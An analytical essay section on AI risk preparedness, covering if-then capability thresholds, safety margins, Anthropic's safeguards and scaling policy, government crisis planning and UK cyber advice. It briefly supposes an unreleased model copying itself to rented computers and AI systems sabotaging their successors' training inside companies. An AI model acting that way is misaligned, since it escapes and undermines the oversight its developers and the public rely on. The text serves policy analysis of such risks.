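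Overconfidence makes this worse. If a developer believes the standard deviation is two months when it is really four, they will finish the safeguards after 7.9 months, and by then there is about a 15% chance that onset has already happened. Errors of this size are realistic, since in April 2026 the best hacking model was seven months ahead of Epoch's trend.

Expensive precautions are worthwhile only when the danger is likely enough. If stopping a training run costs half as much as the loss it would prevent, stopping makes sense only if that loss is more than 50% likely. Better forecasts are most valuable for decisions like this one. Cheap safeguards that take a long time to build are better put in place without waiting for a forecast, as building codes are for earthquakes.

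### If-then commitments

Many AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, under which they apply particular safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. Tests detect the crossing, so nobody has to forecast its date. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, write that such commitments partly avoid the need for prediction.

A tripwire placed exactly at the threshold would give no time to prepare, so companies add a safety margin. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 let the company release a model with basic safeguards only if the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds. If a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to strengthen the safeguards and run a further test to confirm that they were enough. Companies also have to test often enough to notice a change. Anthropic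 publishes an analysis of each model it releases, and in 2026 it began issuing broader risk reports, which it expected to publish every three to six months.

The margin has to cover the growth in ability between two tests and during the time it takes to build the safeguards. If ability doubles every d months, the tripwire should be below the threshold by a factor of

2^((months between tests + months to prepare)/d)

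Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 12 hours on hacking tasks, the developer tests every six months, and its safeguards take another six months to build. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows 5.9-fold over those 12 months, so the tripwire for starting work on the safeguards should be at about two hours. But if the doubling time falls to half that, the horizon can grow from two hours to 12 in about six months. The developer could then discover in a single test that a model had passed both the tripwire and the threshold. An if-then commitment may not require a date, but setting its safety margin requires a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow.

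Precaution also depends on having a suitable test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests by the time it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether that model could automate research.

Good tests for biological weapons risk may be too slow, because studies that measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task can take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose estimating a new model's effect from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. Researchers would run a new trial only occasionally, as a check, or when the estimate exceeded a level set in advance. This is a sensible way to decide which models need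 a new trial, but Vaccaro and colleagues also find that the existing trials are few and often too small, so there is little data to fit the formula to.

Some researchers argue that safety trials should reverse the usual statistical priorities, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement in people's performance.

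### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied a safety margin when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons not to need stronger protection. But it had improved on some related tests, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold soon. The company therefore decided to give its next top model stronger protection even if it had not yet established that the model needed it, because it wanted to be ready in time and expected to need practice with the new safeguards.

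Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the stronger safeguards, and it was still investigating when it released the model. It noted that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. To wait for certainty, Anthropic would therefore have had to either delay the release or leave the model less protected in the meantime.

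The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' questions and Claude's answers. They block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights (the values set in training) from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be easier to catch.

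These precautions had fairly small drawbacks. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. If they could prevent a biological attack, even a small chance that the model had crossed the threshold was enough to justify them. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model of the same generation, had not come near the threshold, so it was not raising the alarm about every model.

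Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 if the model turned out not to need them. By July 2026, its policy was to maintain or improve them. The safeguards had begun as a precaution that could be lifted, like a storm warning, and had become more like a building code, which stays in force whether or not a danger is forecast.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets the company declare a threshold met on the basis of a forecast. The threshold for automated AI research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in progress, or if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,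 not because of what it had observed in current ones.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the filing with its earlier versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. Much of its evidence comes from finished models, and by the time their scores show faster progress, the research that produced the models is over. Defining the threshold to include expected progress lets the company act before those scores arrive.

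The evidence from earlier in the year shows how hard it would be to tell from observations alone whether a threshold had been crossed. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. METR found it plausible that the factor had passed two by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

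However, a threshold that counts as met when a developer expects to cross it is a forecast rather than a tripwire, and outsiders can't check this forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

The value of early notice also depends on the response. The policy calls for Anthropic to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats in the records, carry out ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish its findings, but it doesn't require the company to slow down. Some of this preparation takes a long time, which is a good reason to start early. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of the ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September because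 it had given other security work priority.

Companies can also change the thresholds that trigger their safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a leading company to rewrite a threshold if one of its models crosses it in a way that seems harmless. That could be reasonable when the threshold was badly drawn, but it means outsiders can't be sure which safeguards a future crossing will trigger.

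### Preparing to respond

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments should plan around what they can do in a crisis instead of trying to predict which crisis will come. Their example is pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. The UK's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, a rule that could exclude a new AI danger until it is too late to prepare.

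Their method has three steps:

1. Write a varied set of scenarios for each of four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, give eight combinations for each kind, and the planners include a scenario for every combination.
2. List what a government might need to do, such as shutting down a model or restricting access to computing power. For each scenario, rate whether the action would apply, whether the government could take it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work and what side effects it would have.
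3. Choose a rule for setting priorities. One rule favours actions that help in many scenarios without backfiring. Another considers only the worst scenarios.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out today who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and whether that agency has the legal power to order a shutdown.

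In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible actions and judged that most of the 13 would not be available in time without preparation. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But mobilising institutions was rated able to stop a crisis by itself in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting the deployment of AI systems. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 actions were rated both necessary and irreplaceable, so the whole response could fail if one of them was missing.

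Mengesha and colleagues stress that these results are tentative, because members of their own team gave the ratings and no action had more than two raters. The approach also still requires forecasts. A government that can take only some of the actions has to decide how much weight to give each scenario, and giving them all equal weight is also a judgment about what matters. But an agency with clear authority and trained staff is useful in many scenarios, so its value depends much less on predicting the date accurately.

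### The UK's advice after Zero Energy

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar approach on 1 December 2026, the day AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy range. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is addressed to all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advises them to:

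- disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need the connection
- install security updates on the remaining exposed systems within hours rather than days
- replace or remove old systems that they can't update or monitor
- keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack

fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* observes that none of the advice is new, but the NCSC wants organisations to follow it faster. The NCSC also warned that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

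Like a building code, most of these measures don't depend on knowing when the danger will come. They help against human attackers as well as AI. The NCSC did forecast that similar hacking ability will probably reach open-weight models during 2027. If AISI's estimate of the lag holds, this could happen in the first few months of the year. An organisation can install an update before then, but may not be able to replace an old system its business depends on.

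The NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. But it pointed out that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in November of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents over the following months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials had seen a surge in the number of flaws software makers were finding, but no matching rise in attacks. If the rise never comes, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was a false alarm or the precautions worked.

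### Can developers simply wait?

AI developers cause the onset of new capabilities and can delay it, whereas seismologists can't postpone an earthquake. A developer can pause a training run to test the model, or finish the model and hold back its release until safeguards are ready. This seems to make prediction much less necessary. If tests reliably detect a dangerous ability before anyone can misuse it, the developer doesn't need to predict when it will appear.

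A forecast would still shorten the wait for safeguards. Suppose a new model needs safeguards that take six months to build. A developer who discovers this when the model is finished has to delay the release by six months. With four months' warning, the delay is only two months, and the developer is more likely to accept it.

Competition is the main objection to relying on delay. Suppose three companies will reach a dangerous capability in 10, 12 and 13 months. If the first company waits an extra six months, it loses its lead, and the capability arrives only two months later, in 12 months instead of 10.

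Anthropic made this argument when it changed its policy in February 2026, saying that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious developer would no longer be able to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's October filing that Anthropic will not slow down by itself.

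Every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them waits. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going. But the collective problem is real, and a company can't solve it by forecasting better. Mengesha and colleagues think governments should be able to verify and enforce if-then commitments, because commercial pressure otherwise tends to override voluntary restraint. A rule that binds all three companies in the example would delay the onset by the full six months.

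Holding back a release also doesn't limit use inside the company. A developer can use a new model in its own research months before the public hears of it. According to Anthropic's policy, the near-term risk of sabotage by AI systems is likely to be greatest inside major AI companies, where models could influence how their successors are trained and tested. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model.

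For automated AI research, the onset in use comes when a company starts using the model internally. To delay it, the company would have to stop using its best model for research and give up a speed-up that its rivals may already have.
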